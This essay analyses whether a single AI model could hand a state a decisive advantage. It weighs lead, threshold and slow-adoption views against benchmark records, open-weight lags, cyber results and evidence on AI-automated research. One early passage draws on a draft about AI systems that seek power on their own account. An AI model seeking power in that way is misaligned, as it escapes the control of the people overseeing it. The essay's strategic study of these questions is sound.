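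This view's rejection of a finish line is also less firm than it sounds. In the better scenario, the lead attracts allies, customers and talent, which extend it further. If that cycle continued long enough, the contest could be over in practice without anyone having crossed a finish line.

### How long it takes to use a lead

A lead is of little use if it closes before its owner can do anything with it. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, in *The polarity problem*, express this as an inequality. Their draft is about AI systems that seek power on their own account, but the same reasoning applies to states. Let A be the time the leader needs to prepare and carry out an attack that permanently disables its rival, L the time by which the rival lags behind, and D the time the rival needs to prepare a defence once it has reached the same stage. The leader wins if

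A < L + D.

The time it takes to develop the AI doesn't appear, because the model assumes that both sides need equally long. In one example, the average lag is 60 units of time, an attack takes 6 and a defence takes 3, and the leader is almost certain to win. In another, the lag is 15, an attack takes 30 and a defence still takes 3, and the leader's chance of winning is about 0.3%.

How long a lead must be to be decisive depends on the kind of attack. If a leader could disable its rival in two months by hacking alone, a three-month lead would be enough. If it first had to spend three years building missile interceptors, a two-year lead would be too short against a rival that could prepare a defence within six months once it caught up. Anthropic expects states to field new AI abilities in hacking or autonomous targeting within weeks, but those abilities are only part of what a state would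 need to defeat a nuclear power.

*Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (Wu, 2022), a student dissertation, argues that becoming able to resist domination usually takes less time than becoming able to dominate. More than six years passed between the discovery of fission in 1938 and the first nuclear bomb test in July 1945, and Wu thinks rivals could use such a delay to prepare. If Wu is right, D is usually short and the lag has to cover almost the whole time needed for the attack.

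### When new models arrive faster than rivals can copy them

The faster a rival can copy the leader, the less a given delay sets it back. In the online discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, Kokotajlo and Davidson disagreed about whether AI would speed up copying as much as invention. Kokotajlo argued that if the leader's AI invented things 100 times faster than people do, foreign engineers would still need months to take a new product apart and work out how to make it. He also argued that spying would become harder once AI systems had replaced the employees who might talk. Davidson replied that copiers have clues to start from, so AI should speed up copying at least as much as invention.

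Davidson was imagining similarly good AI on both sides, while Kokotajlo was imagining a follower with much weaker AI or none. Kokotajlo took his figures from *AI 2027*, a scenario he helped to write. In that scenario, by the time the leader's research is 100 times faster than human research, a project six months behind has not yet matched the best human researchers. Davidson accepted that copying might then be too slow. But he pointed out that the follower would have roughly equal AI once the intelligence explosion reached its limits, and could still recover if building the new factories and robots took many more years. Other companies might help it. ASML, the Dutch company with a near-monopoly on the most advanced chip-making machines, could refuse the leader's terms and deal with the follower six months later. Kokotajlo thought the leader would get round this, perhaps by hacking ASML or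 buying it.

They were both right about the case they had in mind. Together, the two cases suggest that a follower copies more slowly the further behind it falls, so a short lag may stay short while a longer one keeps growing.

Suppose a rival takes six months to match each new model. If a new generation arrives every six months, the rival stays about one generation behind, and on the lead view it can still compete. If a new generation arrives every 12 days, the same six months put the rival 15 generations behind, the gap between level 30 and level 15, even though the rival is no slower and no generation is much better than the last.

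Once generations arrive much faster than rivals can copy them, the lead view and the threshold view agree in practice that whoever owns the model that starts the fast run can pull away. If training takes too long to release a new model every 12 days, the leader might instead release a single model with 15 generations' worth of improvements, which would make the threshold view literally true. The two views would still disagree about a rival only 12 days behind, which should remain competitive according to the lead view. A state that stole the first model of such a run but couldn't improve it would be 15 generations behind again after six months.

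## The view that slow adoption keeps any one model from being decisive

In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's inequality, the longer an attack takes to prepare, the longer the leader's lead has to last. Proponents of the adoption view think preparation would take many years, because people first have to build things with a better model and change how they work. Even a very large improvement from one model to the next would have little effect on the outcome if both sides had the newer model before either had learned to use it well.

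### Invention, application and adoption

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case for slow adoption in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI with electricity and the internet, and expect it to transform economies and societies over decades. They divide this process into invention, innovation and diffusion. In an example from a review in the law journal Jotwell, a new language model is an invention, a legal research tool that uses it is an innovation, and diffusion happens when many law firms adopt the tool.

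An AI company can now release a new model to hundreds of millions of people on the day it is finished. In a follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that this reach is weak evidence of how much people use the model, or for what. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of its users used one on any given day. A survey by the American Medical Association found that most doctors used AI, but many of their uses were mundane, such as transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before.

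The first figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Use of thinking models rose sharply when OpenAI released GPT-5, which chose between models automatically, so part of the obstacle had been having to select a thinking model from a menu. The doctors are a better example because a product update doesn't change their malpractice liability or professional codes.

Narayanan and Kapoor also find that AI often speeds up parts of the work that weren't the bottleneck. Earlier technology has already made many of the easy gains, and what remains slow is often slow because of regulation or because several organisations would have to change together. Air traffic control still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks, and a more capable model would not fix that by itself.

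This is why they think neither a disappointing model nor a spectacular one should change anyone's mind about their argument. They apply the argument even to self-improving AI, because they think the main limits lie outside the AI system. They concede in a footnote that they are more likely to be wrong if self-improving AI arrives.

### How electricity reached factories and armed forces

*Engines of Power*, by the political scientists Ding and Dafoe (2021), applies similar reasoning to war. It distinguishes narrow military technologies, such as nuclear weapons and submarines, from general-purpose technologies, such as electricity (its main example), steam power and computers. A general-purpose technology keeps improving, can be used almost everywhere, and has its full effect only when other technologies and organisations change to suit it.

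| Stage | Electric power in American factories | Radio in war |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | Practical dynamos appear in the 1870s | Heinrich Hertz demonstrates radio waves in 1888 |
| Application | Electric motors supply just under 5% of factory horsepower in 1899 | The British fleet gets wireless telegraphs in 1900, and navies first use radio in war in 1904–05 |
| Adoption | Motors supply 55% of horsepower by 1919, and productivity surges in the 1920s | The Royal Navy has a "patchy global network" by 1914, and Germany's air force has a full set of radio equipment in 1938 |

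Factory owners gained little at first by replacing a steam engine with a single large electric motor, because the motor still drove every machine through shafts and belts. The big gains came when each machine had its own motor, which let owners rearrange the whole factory. The IMF (2025) describes the same pattern with steam power, which required workers to move into factories, and with computers, which required firms to reorganise their administration.

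Armed forces had to reorganise too. The American navy could have used radio from 1899 but took about fifteen years to integrate it fully, partly because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority on board. The navy also needed people who understood the equipment. Bradley Fiske, a naval officer and inventor, proposed a corps of military electricians in 1890, and the United States formed its first one eight years later, during the war with Spain.

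Even Fiske, who was unusually far-sighted about electricity, wrote in 1904 that radio had "no military usefulness whatever". Popular writers and inventors expected too much, imagining electric rays that would destroy armies at a distance, but these never appeared. Electricity changed war mainly through communications, better control of guns and cheaper mass production. People who now expect AI to win wars through one overwhelming weapon may be making the same mistake.

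Submarines spread much faster. The American navy introduced the first modern one in 1900, and all the leading navies had substantial fleets by 1913. Russia's were about as good as Britain's, although Russia was far behind in electrical communications. Ding and Dafoe attribute the difference to the industry each technology needed. A navy could run submarines with a fairly small group of specialists, but an electrified army needed engineers, factories and suppliers throughout the country. Russia had pioneered radio jamming in 1904, yet in 1914 the Germans could read its army's messages at Tannenberg, where they took 100,000 prisoners. When the war cut off imports, Russian industry couldn't make the transformers and instruments it needed.

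Ding and Dafoe think AI is much more like electricity than like the submarine. If they are right, a state that steals a model is like an army that has acquired one good dynamo, whereas a few thousand skilled people might be enough to exploit a technology like the submarine. Ding and Dafoe date the present wave of AI from the early 2010s and suggest that its largest military effects might not arrive until around the 2050s.

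That date deserves little weight. It comes from a single case, and Ding and Dafoe acknowledge evidence that new technologies now raise productivity sooner than they used to. AI also differs from electricity because it could help with its own adoption. An AI able to do an engineer's job could help redesign a factory, write the software that connects the AI to older systems and teach people to use it. It might also work with the documents and programs that people already use. These abilities wouldn't persuade a navy captain to give up authority, but they could shorten the process by decades.

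### What a better model cannot do at once

If a new model designed an excellent missile interceptor on its first day, engineers would still have to build and test a prototype, correct the faults that only appear in flight, and set up factories to make thousands of interceptors. Crews would also have to learn to use them. Better AI could speed up all these steps, especially design and simulation, but a better design would not make metal, explosives or test ranges available any sooner.

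Ding and Dafoe's figures for aircraft show how long production takes to expand even in an emergency. Britain had 154 aeroplanes when the First World War began, and it took four years of total war for its factories to reach an output of 30,000 a year. Training is slow for similar reasons. In 1942, Britain set up a new corps to maintain and repair its army's equipment, and by May 1945 the corps had 158,000 members.

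Nuclear deterrence makes these delays more important. A state might benefit in a conventional war from putting a new system into a tenth of its units, but a tenth of a missile shield is almost useless against a nuclear rival. The leading state would therefore have to finish most of a huge building programme before gaining a decisive advantage. Meanwhile, its rival could watch the factories go up and build more missiles.

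The adoption view is strongest here, and it doesn't require anyone to believe that AI will be useless in war for decades.

### Uses that need little adoption

Some uses skip most of this process. Anthropic claimed in May 2026 that governments could field new AI abilities "in weeks, not years", and gave three examples: autonomous targeting, finding software vulnerabilities, and coordinating drone swarms.

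The claim that one model could be decisive is most convincing for software vulnerabilities. A model that finds software flaws can start on existing programs immediately, and a small team of specialists can use what it finds without building a factory or retraining an army. According to Anthropic, Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in one month with access to Claude Mythos Preview than in all of 2025. That was defensive work by a company that already had the right engineers, but an intelligence agency has such people too.

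Targeting and drone swarms are harder cases for this view. A state with thousands of suitable drones might improve them with a software update, but a state without them would have to build them first. Commanders would also want to know how the new software behaves when an enemy jams its signals or tries to fool it. Anthropic reports that the Chinese army is already buying commercial AI, including DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. That shows that armed forces have started to adopt AI, but not that they can adopt each new model within weeks.

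The history of electricity supports Anthropic on one point. A few specialists can change the course of a war with a new technology long before its typical use matures, which can take fifty years. British radio intelligence tracked German communications at sea in the First World War, and Ding and Dafoe quote an assessment that radio intelligence was the most important single factor in defeating Germany's submarines. British codebreakers also read German diplomatic messages, including the Zimmermann telegram, which helped bring the United States into the war. Most armed forces did not fully adopt radio until long afterwards.

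Spies and hackers are the obvious candidates to use AI without a long delay, so the slow adoption Ding and Dafoe describe can't rule out a model with large and sudden effects. It is less clear that those effects could be decisive. A hacking campaign might cripple a rival's economy for a time, but the rival could repair its systems and might retaliate with weapons that still worked. If a model could disable a whole nuclear arsenal by hacking alone, the slow-adoption view would be wrong in the most important case.

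### When slow adoption itself creates a lasting lead

Slow adoption gives a follower time to catch up, but it can also reward whoever starts first. A country that uses AI widely learns from using it and can spend the extra income on more chips. In the RAND report *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma (2026) models how such a lead might become permanent.

The model tracks gaps between a leading bloc and a following bloc in the quality of their AI, how widely their economies use it, and how much hardware is available to run it. Left alone, the gaps usually shrink as the follower copies and invests, but they also widen one another. Better AI gets more use, and more use provides data and experience that improve the AI. Both raise the leader's income, which buys hardware for still more use.

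When hardware is plentiful, and better AI doesn't directly speed up AI progress, the leader pulls away if

β × ρ > λ₁ × λ₂.

Here β measures how strongly a lead in use adds to the lead in quality, and ρ measures the reverse effect. The other two numbers are the yearly rates at which the leads in quality and use would shrink if they didn't affect each other. Sytsma measures all gaps in logarithms, so doubling a gap turns a twofold lead into a fourfold one.

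Suppose the leader starts with twofold leads in both quality and use, and each would shrink at 20% a year on its own. If β and ρ are both 0.1, the leads fall to about 1.4 times after seven years and 1.2 times after fourteen. If both are 0.3, the leads grow to about 4 times after seven years and 17 times after fourteen, without any sudden jump in ability.

A shortage of hardware slows the leader down, but it can also protect the lead. If the leader is 100 times as rich as the follower and spends a tenth of its income on AI hardware, it spends ten times the follower's entire output every year, which the follower cannot match. A tenth of national income would be a wartime level of effort. By comparison, worldwide spending on cloud infrastructure in late 2025 was at an annual rate of about $410 billion, or roughly 0.4% of world output.

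Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with randomly chosen values and counted how often the leader became 100 times as rich as the follower within 20 years. This happened in 39% to 62% of runs, depending on the length of the initial head start and how quickly investment responded. In about a fifth of all runs, the system tended back towards equality.

These percentages are a poor guide to how likely such an outcome is, because they depend heavily on the ranges Sytsma chose. One input determines whether better AI directly speeds up further AI progress, and it does in about five-eighths of that input's range. Runs with this kind of self-improvement, which is the mechanism behind the threshold view, produced 96% of the hundredfold gaps. Of the roughly 1,500 runs without it, only 82, or about 5%, reached a hundredfold gap, almost all by reinvesting income in hardware. So a lasting lead through adoption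 alone is possible in the model but unusual.

A hundredfold gap also takes longer to open without self-improvement. In a shorter essay with the same title, *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma gives a median of about 14.5 years, compared with about 10 years with self-improvement. Sytsma also simulated a follower that waited until the leader was five times as rich before trying to slow the leader's research and restrict its access to hardware. This prevented a hundredfold gap in more than 90% of the cases without self-improvement, but in only 12% of the cases with it. Weaker early measures worked better than stronger late ones.

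The model tracks income and leaves out military power, alliances and other countries. It assumes that AI is reliable, stays under control and can replace human workers completely. Nuclear weapons might still deter a country 100 times as rich as its rival, so "decisive" has a weaker meaning here than in Bostrom's definition.

Sytsma doesn't model a one-off theft, but the equations suggest that stealing the leader's best model would close the gap in quality at once and leave the gaps in use and hardware unchanged. In the example where β and ρ are 0.3, the leader's wider use of AI would soon put it ahead in quality again, and both leads would return to their old size after about seven years. The delay is the same however large the leads are at the time of the theft, so on these assumptions a state that waits for a better model gains no more time than one that steals early. To keep its gains,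 the state would have to get its own firms and ministries using the model within those seven years.

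## How large the steps between model generations have been, and how soon rivals match them

A state that waits to steal a later model is betting that it will be far better than today's. Several years of test results show that the steps between leading models have usually been small on broad measures, and that rivals have matched them within weeks or months. The steps have sometimes been much larger on single abilities.

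### Jumps measured in years

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the history of technology for clues about AI, measures a jump by how many years of progress at the earlier rate it equals. The group's *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* gives the example of chess programs, which in 2007 made a little over five years' worth of progress at once.

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports a search of 37 technological trends for such jumps. Ten events clearly added more than a century of progress, and five more added between ten and a hundred years. Another 48 seemed to add at least ten years, but the trends before them were too unclear for anyone to be confident.

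Technology in general probably jumps less often than this. AI Impacts (2019) began with about ninety suggestions of possible jumps, many of them answers to questions on Facebook and Quora, so the survey mostly covers cases where people already expected a jump. Nuño Sempere found big jumps in 12 of 50 technologies in *A prior for technological discontinuities*. He guessed that about four would still count after closer study, and suspected that even four was too many.

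Several of Grace's ten largest jumps gave nobody much power. The steamship *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship but lost money for years. Germany's Paris Gun fired shells 25 miles into the air, when the previous record was about one mile, but it could reliably hit only a target the size of a city. The first transatlantic telegraph cable took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship was still faster for any message longer than about 1,400 words.

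The size of a jump also depends on which earlier trend it is measured against. The *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of trend if ships had been growing at a steady rate, but only 11 to 13 years ahead if their growth was already accelerating. AI progress has sped up too, so the size of a jump between models depends on the same choice.

Aircraft are perhaps the best guide to AI. Their speed and range grew gradually from 1903, but none crossed the Atlantic nonstop until 1919. By then they were about four times as fast as the best passenger liners, so the record for crossing the ocean jumped all at once. Intercontinental missiles brought a similar jump in 1957, cutting the time to deliver a weapon from Moscow to New York from about 14 hours to 24 minutes. A missile that flies unpowered for most of its journey has to be extremely fast to get that far at all. Grace thinks anyone watching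 rocket speeds could have predicted the jump.

### Small steps on a broad index

The research organisation Epoch AI combines more than 50 benchmarks, or standard tests, into a score called the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4 scored about 126 on its release in March 2023, and GPT-5.5 Pro scored about 161 in April 2026. According to Epoch AI, the best score rose by about 8 points a year until April 2024 and by about 15 a year after that. The speed-up came at roughly the time companies began to build reasoning models, such as ChatGPT's "thinking" models.

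The two largest steps between one record and the next since GPT-4 were about 6 points each. OpenAI made both in late 2024, with its first reasoning models in September and o1 in December. The second step raised the record from 136.6 to 142.7, according to Epoch AI's figures.

At 15 points a year, o1's 6-point gain is about five months of progress. Because o1 arrived three months after the previous record, it put the index less than two months ahead of the trend. Measured against the slower trend from before April 2024, the same step was nine months of progress and put the index about six months ahead. Both gains are far smaller than the smallest jumps in AI Impacts' survey. Ten years of progress at the recent pace would be 150 points, more than four times the rise from GPT-4 to GPT-5.5 Pro.

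Ten years is a very demanding standard for a field this young. Under Davidson and Houlden's forecasts, an intelligence explosion might produce a single model with three years' worth of progress. That model would raise the record by 45 points, over seven times the largest step so far.

Small improvements between successive models add up. Epoch AI found dramatic gains from GPT-4 to GPT-5 on the benchmarks of the day, as it had from GPT-3 to GPT-4. GPT-5 scored 24 points more than GPT-4, but it came out 29 months later, and successive models released in between had already made most of that gain.

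### How long a model stays in front

Between February 2024 and June 2026, 17 models took the top place on the index. Epoch AI calculated that they held it for a median of about seven weeks. GPT-4 had led for 352 days before that, and the longest lead since was o1's, at 98 days.

Epoch counts any improvement as a change of leader, and some of the changes were well within the margin of error. For example, GPT-5 Pro overtook GPT-5 by half a point, but GPT-5's score could plausibly have been anywhere from 147 to 156. Epoch says several leads would be moderately longer if it ignored such small differences.

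A company can also stay ahead by replacing its own leading model. The table lists the last six leading models of that period, by Epoch's scores, and how long another company took to match or beat each one's score.

| New leader | Released | Step above the last leader, in points | The same step in months of progress, at 15 points a year | Days until a rival company matched it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
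| GPT-5 Pro (OpenAI) | October 2025 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 42 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | November 2025 | 3.0 | 2.4 | 23 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro (OpenAI) | December 2025 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 56 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex (OpenAI) | February 2026 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 70 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro (OpenAI) | March 2026 | 2.1 | 1.6 | 84 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | April 2026 | 3.4 | 2.7 | Not by mid-June |

OpenAI led without interruption from December to June, so one company can keep the lead for much longer than seven weeks. But its rivals were never far behind. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 came out on the same day as GPT-5.3 Codex and scored only 0.3 points lower. Claude Fable 5 came equally close to GPT-5.5 Pro after 47 days.

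These figures for recent AI fit the lead view better than the threshold view. Between October 2025 and June 2026, whenever a company took the lead, its main competitors roughly matched its model within about three months, and each new leader was only slightly better than the last. GPT-4 had stayed in front for almost a year before its rivals caught up.

### Steps that an average hides

Progress on a single ability can be far more abrupt. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles whose rules the player has to work out. People can solve all of them. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, the best frontier model scored about 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 scored 30% in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September on the foundation's standard set-up, which is the fair one for comparing models. On the same day, Astra scored 99.9% with a different set-up that used memory-management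 features designed by OpenAI.

Nobody can say how many years of progress this was, because a new test has no earlier trend to compare it with. For the same reason, AI Impacts leaves out measures that start from zero. But a rise from almost nothing to well over half in six months is much sharper than the index's gradual rise.

If a new model raised the score on one of 50 equally weighted benchmarks from 0% to 60%, the average would rise by only 1.2 points. Epoch AI's method is more complicated than a simple average, but it also blends a sudden gain on one test with ordinary gains on the rest. Epoch therefore calculates separate indices for some fields, including cybersecurity, which should make a sudden gain in one of those fields easier to see.

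Average scores are a poor guide to strategic importance because states don't need every ability equally. A model that suddenly became excellent at finding submarines might score only slightly higher on an index of mathematics, programming and general knowledge.

A jump can also come from the structure of a task. Suppose a task has 32 steps, and one mistake ruins the attempt. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time will complete about 3% of its attempts. At 95% it will complete 19%, and at 98% it will complete 52%. The model is only slightly more reliable at each step, but someone who records only finished attempts will see what looks like a sudden new ability.

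### Was Claude Mythos Preview a real step?

Claude Mythos Preview is the best recent candidate for a model that stood out from its predecessors in an area that matters to states. Anthropic announced in April 2026 that the model could find software vulnerabilities on its own, and gave selected partners access before any public release. The index can't be used to judge the model, because Epoch's list of models from that summer includes an early version of it but gives that version no overall score.

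The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests advanced models on a simulated 32-step attack on a computer network. In results the institute published in April and May, Mythos Preview completed the whole attack. The result is notable, but by the arithmetic above, a modest gain in reliability could be enough to finish such a long task for the first time. In real attempts, the chance of success is higher than the arithmetic implies, since a model can often notice a mistake and try again.

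There is better evidence that the change went beyond one simulation. In May, the institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* found that models were also ahead of the earlier trend on its other cyber tasks. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that 21 notable organisations disclosed around 1,500 serious software vulnerabilities in June, more than 3.5 times the highest monthly total before Mythos Preview.

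The June figure partly reflects how hard people were looking. Anthropic's partners had set out to find and fix bugs, and a large organised search would have raised the count even with a somewhat weaker model. Other strong models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, were also available by June. But effort alone can't easily explain a rise of that size, so the step was probably real, at least for this one ability.

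Like Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 completed the 32-step attack. OpenAI released it on 23 April, at most about three weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Anthropic's lead may have been longer, since its partners were using Mythos Preview before the announcement, but OpenAI must also have had GPT-5.5 for some time before releasing it. The two companies seem to have reached the same ability independently and at nearly the same time.

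The gap that matters to a foreign state is between these American models and whatever it can build or download. *China's AI runs on American chips*, by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, said that people expected China to have a model as good as Mythos within months. If China's usual lag of about half a year applied, that would mean roughly October 2026. Half a year is a long time for a state to be exposed to attacks it cannot match, but it is much shorter than the time needed to build a missile shield.

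### How far behind the followers are

Most of the best Chinese models have open weights, meaning anyone can download and run them. A state doesn't have to steal these, so a model is only worth stealing if it is better than them. The open models also give the best public measure of how quickly followers catch up.

Epoch AI found that from January to late May 2026, the best open-weight model on each day was, on average, about as good as the frontier had been four months before. Epoch counted the open-weight model as level with an older frontier model if the older one was not clearly better, given the uncertainty in the scores. If the open-weight model had to score higher, the average lag was six months. The average gap was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch had found an average lag of three months for January 2023 to October 2025.

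Epoch thinks the true gap may be larger. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, possibly because their developers work harder to raise their public scores. The leading companies also don't always release their best models.

Estimates vary a lot with the measure.

| Who is behind | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Best open-weight models, January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test | Epoch AI |
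| Best Chinese models across dozens of tests, 2026 | 6.5 months | 80,000 Hours |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | About 8 months | US standards institute NIST, as reported by Inc. Russia |
| Best open-weight model on cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months | Barry |
| Best open-weight model overall, December 2026 | 3 months | Raschka |
| Best American open-weight model, December 2026 | 6 months | Raschka |

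The NIST figure reported by Inc. Russia fits Epoch's scores well. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored just under 150 in April, about what GPT-5 had scored eight and a half months earlier. V4 Pro was not the best open-weight model at the time, so it lagged by more than the leading open-weight models do on average.

The cybersecurity figure comes from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which used Epoch's separate index for that field. The best open-weight model on that index was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu. It was further behind than open-weight leaders usually are on the general index, so a follower's average lag may not apply to the abilities a state wants most.

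Some reports make the gap look much smaller. In October 2026, Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* cited a Bloomberg Intelligence analysis that put the gap at 3%, down from 15% earlier in the year. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 on one benchmark, and Anthropic's best model scored 83.4. Such percentages are hard to interpret because a leader near the top of a test has little room to pull ahead, and a two-point difference could represent a few weeks of work or most of a year.

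Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* reached almost the opposite conclusion in late November. It reported a forecast that Chinese models' lag might grow to nine months, because the United States had tightened its rules on renting chips abroad and American companies had made distillation harder. On the general index it used, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. However, the article appears to have applied Barry's cybersecurity figure to AI in general.

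A week or so later, the machine-learning researcher Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found a much shorter lag. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind Claude Fable 5.1, which had reached the same level first. The lag was 64 days when Kimi's weights came out in November, and it grew by a day with each day that passed. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Raschka found that several major open-weight models since 2024 had been roughly two to six months behind at launch.

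These results conflict less than they seem to. Raschka measured how long ago the leaders passed the follower's present level, but a state needs to know how long the follower will take to reach the leader's present level. The two can differ a lot just after the leader makes a large step. On Raschka's scale, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 368 and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337. The leading companies had taken about 84 days to move from Amazon Ergo's level of 323 to Kimi's, and at that pace the remaining 31 points would take about six months. A follower can therefore be three months behind by one measure and six by the other. The six-month estimate is rough because it rests on very few models, and a follower may be able to copy faster than the leader can invent.

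By any of these estimates, free models would usually have overtaken a stolen frontier model within a year, and often within six months. The lag is short partly because of distillation, so it could lengthen if companies found ways to prevent distillation.

### What a smooth past cannot show

According to AI Impacts, a decisive strategic advantage arguably requires a large jump, and its researchers were not convinced by any of the arguments that AI would produce such a jump. The record since GPT-4 fits that judgement, but it is much weaker evidence about the future than it looks.

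Seventeen changes of leader is a small sample. If each new leader had a 16% chance of being a giant step, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing none in 17. At that rate, the next ten leaders would have a better than 80% chance of including a giant step. The true rate may be lower than 16%, but the record alone can't rule that figure out.

A more serious problem is that the threshold view also predicts smooth progress so far. Its supporters expect the jump only when AI can do nearly all of AI research, and none of those 17 models could. Their smooth progress therefore gives little reason to prefer either view. Explosives show that a jump can follow gradual progress. They improved from about half the strength of TNT to twice its strength over roughly a thousand years, and then the first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as strong as TNT. This jump could not have been predicted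 from the earlier trend, because nuclear weapons use a chain reaction that works only above a critical mass.

A feedback loop in AI research might never produce the kind of jump AI Impacts looks for because, as AI Impacts points out, each step would be only a little faster than the last. The index would curve upwards without a sudden jump, but a leader could still pull away, like the first of Kokotajlo's two cars.

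Public scores would also show the change late. A company that had automated its research might keep its best model for internal use, so outsiders would see only ordinary releases for a while. A spy inside the company could learn of the change sooner, which would give a patient thief an advantage over everyone who relies on published benchmarks.

In the missile example, people in 1956 could have seen the change coming from the speed of rockets, but not from records for crossing the Atlantic. This suggests tracking how much AI research is already done by AI, and how much faster the research goes as a result.

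## Whether AI research done by AI is compounding

AI companies already use their own models for much of their research, but that alone doesn't support the threshold view. People who hold that view expect each model generation to speed up research more than the one before, so that progress keeps accelerating. If AI doubles the pace of research only once, work that took four years takes two, but progress then stops accelerating. If the speedup compounds, the next generation might make research four times as fast as it was without AI, and the one after that eight times.

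A company can also automate a lot of work without going much faster. If AI does a quarter of the work on a project instantly and people do the rest at their old speed, the project takes three-quarters as long, so the pace rises by only a third. A rising share of automated work is therefore weak evidence that progress is accelerating.

### What the companies report

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic's Claude models "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). "Led" means AL4, where the AI completes most of a task from a brief instruction while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task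 under close direction. None of the work Anthropic measured had reached AL5.

Anthropic worked out AI's share of the work from Slack messages and other internal records, and used its own models to rate the work. That share is also a poor guide to how much AI's work matters. An AI might lead a thousand routine test runs while a person spends an afternoon choosing the idea they test. Because agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) are cheap, a company may also give them small jobs it would never have paid a person to do, which raises AI's share without replacing anyone.

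People still slow the agents down. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports Anthropic's finding that its agents spent about 80% of their session time waiting for human input. Setting up, directing and supervising AI took up 22% of interactive sessions in spring 2026, up from 10% the previous autumn. Without the waiting, the same sessions would take about a fifth of the time, but that gain depends on whether the agents can do without the instructions, decisions and approvals they wait for.

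OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had built an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, under human direction. People still chose what to work on, and more than half of the agents' successful tasks of four to eight hours needed human intervention. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, reproduced a chart showing that the median OpenAI researcher's daily spending on coding agents rose from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. Willison guessed that the steep rise after late July came when staff got access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. The researchers evidently found the agents useful, but their spending doesn't measure how much research they produced.

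### What agents manage on their own

Outside tests have shown less impressive results. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a test by METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models. METR used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Contestants had made the training 33 times as fast through 82 improvements. METR estimated that each further 1% gain took people about 16 hours, or $2,500, and that most of that time went into ideas that failed. It then asked six AI models to improve an already highly optimised version, with a budget of up to $10,000, and they made only small contributions. At the human rate, though, $10,000 would buy a gain of only about 4%, so even a good result would have looked small.

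In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents a harder kind of task, based on research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents, running Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A run with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers had a similar outcome. Two papers are a tiny sample, and both companies have since released stronger models. In September 2026, the writer Ramez Naam also interpreted OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat.

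*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent that does AI research to a robot that helps pick apples, with higher apples standing for harder improvements. If critics are right that AI finds only the easy improvements, a company that gets such an agent will make one burst of progress and then return to its earlier methods. For the gains to compound, each new agent has to find noticeably harder improvements than the last, and those improvements must be worth enough to cover the cost of building the next agent.

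### How much faster Anthropic's research is going

The best evidence about pace comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026). METR's researchers spent 11 weeks studying internal data, including benchmark scores for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them.

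According to The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the main calculation used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores since October 2025 had risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain the acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI. Other causes probably mattered more in late 2025.

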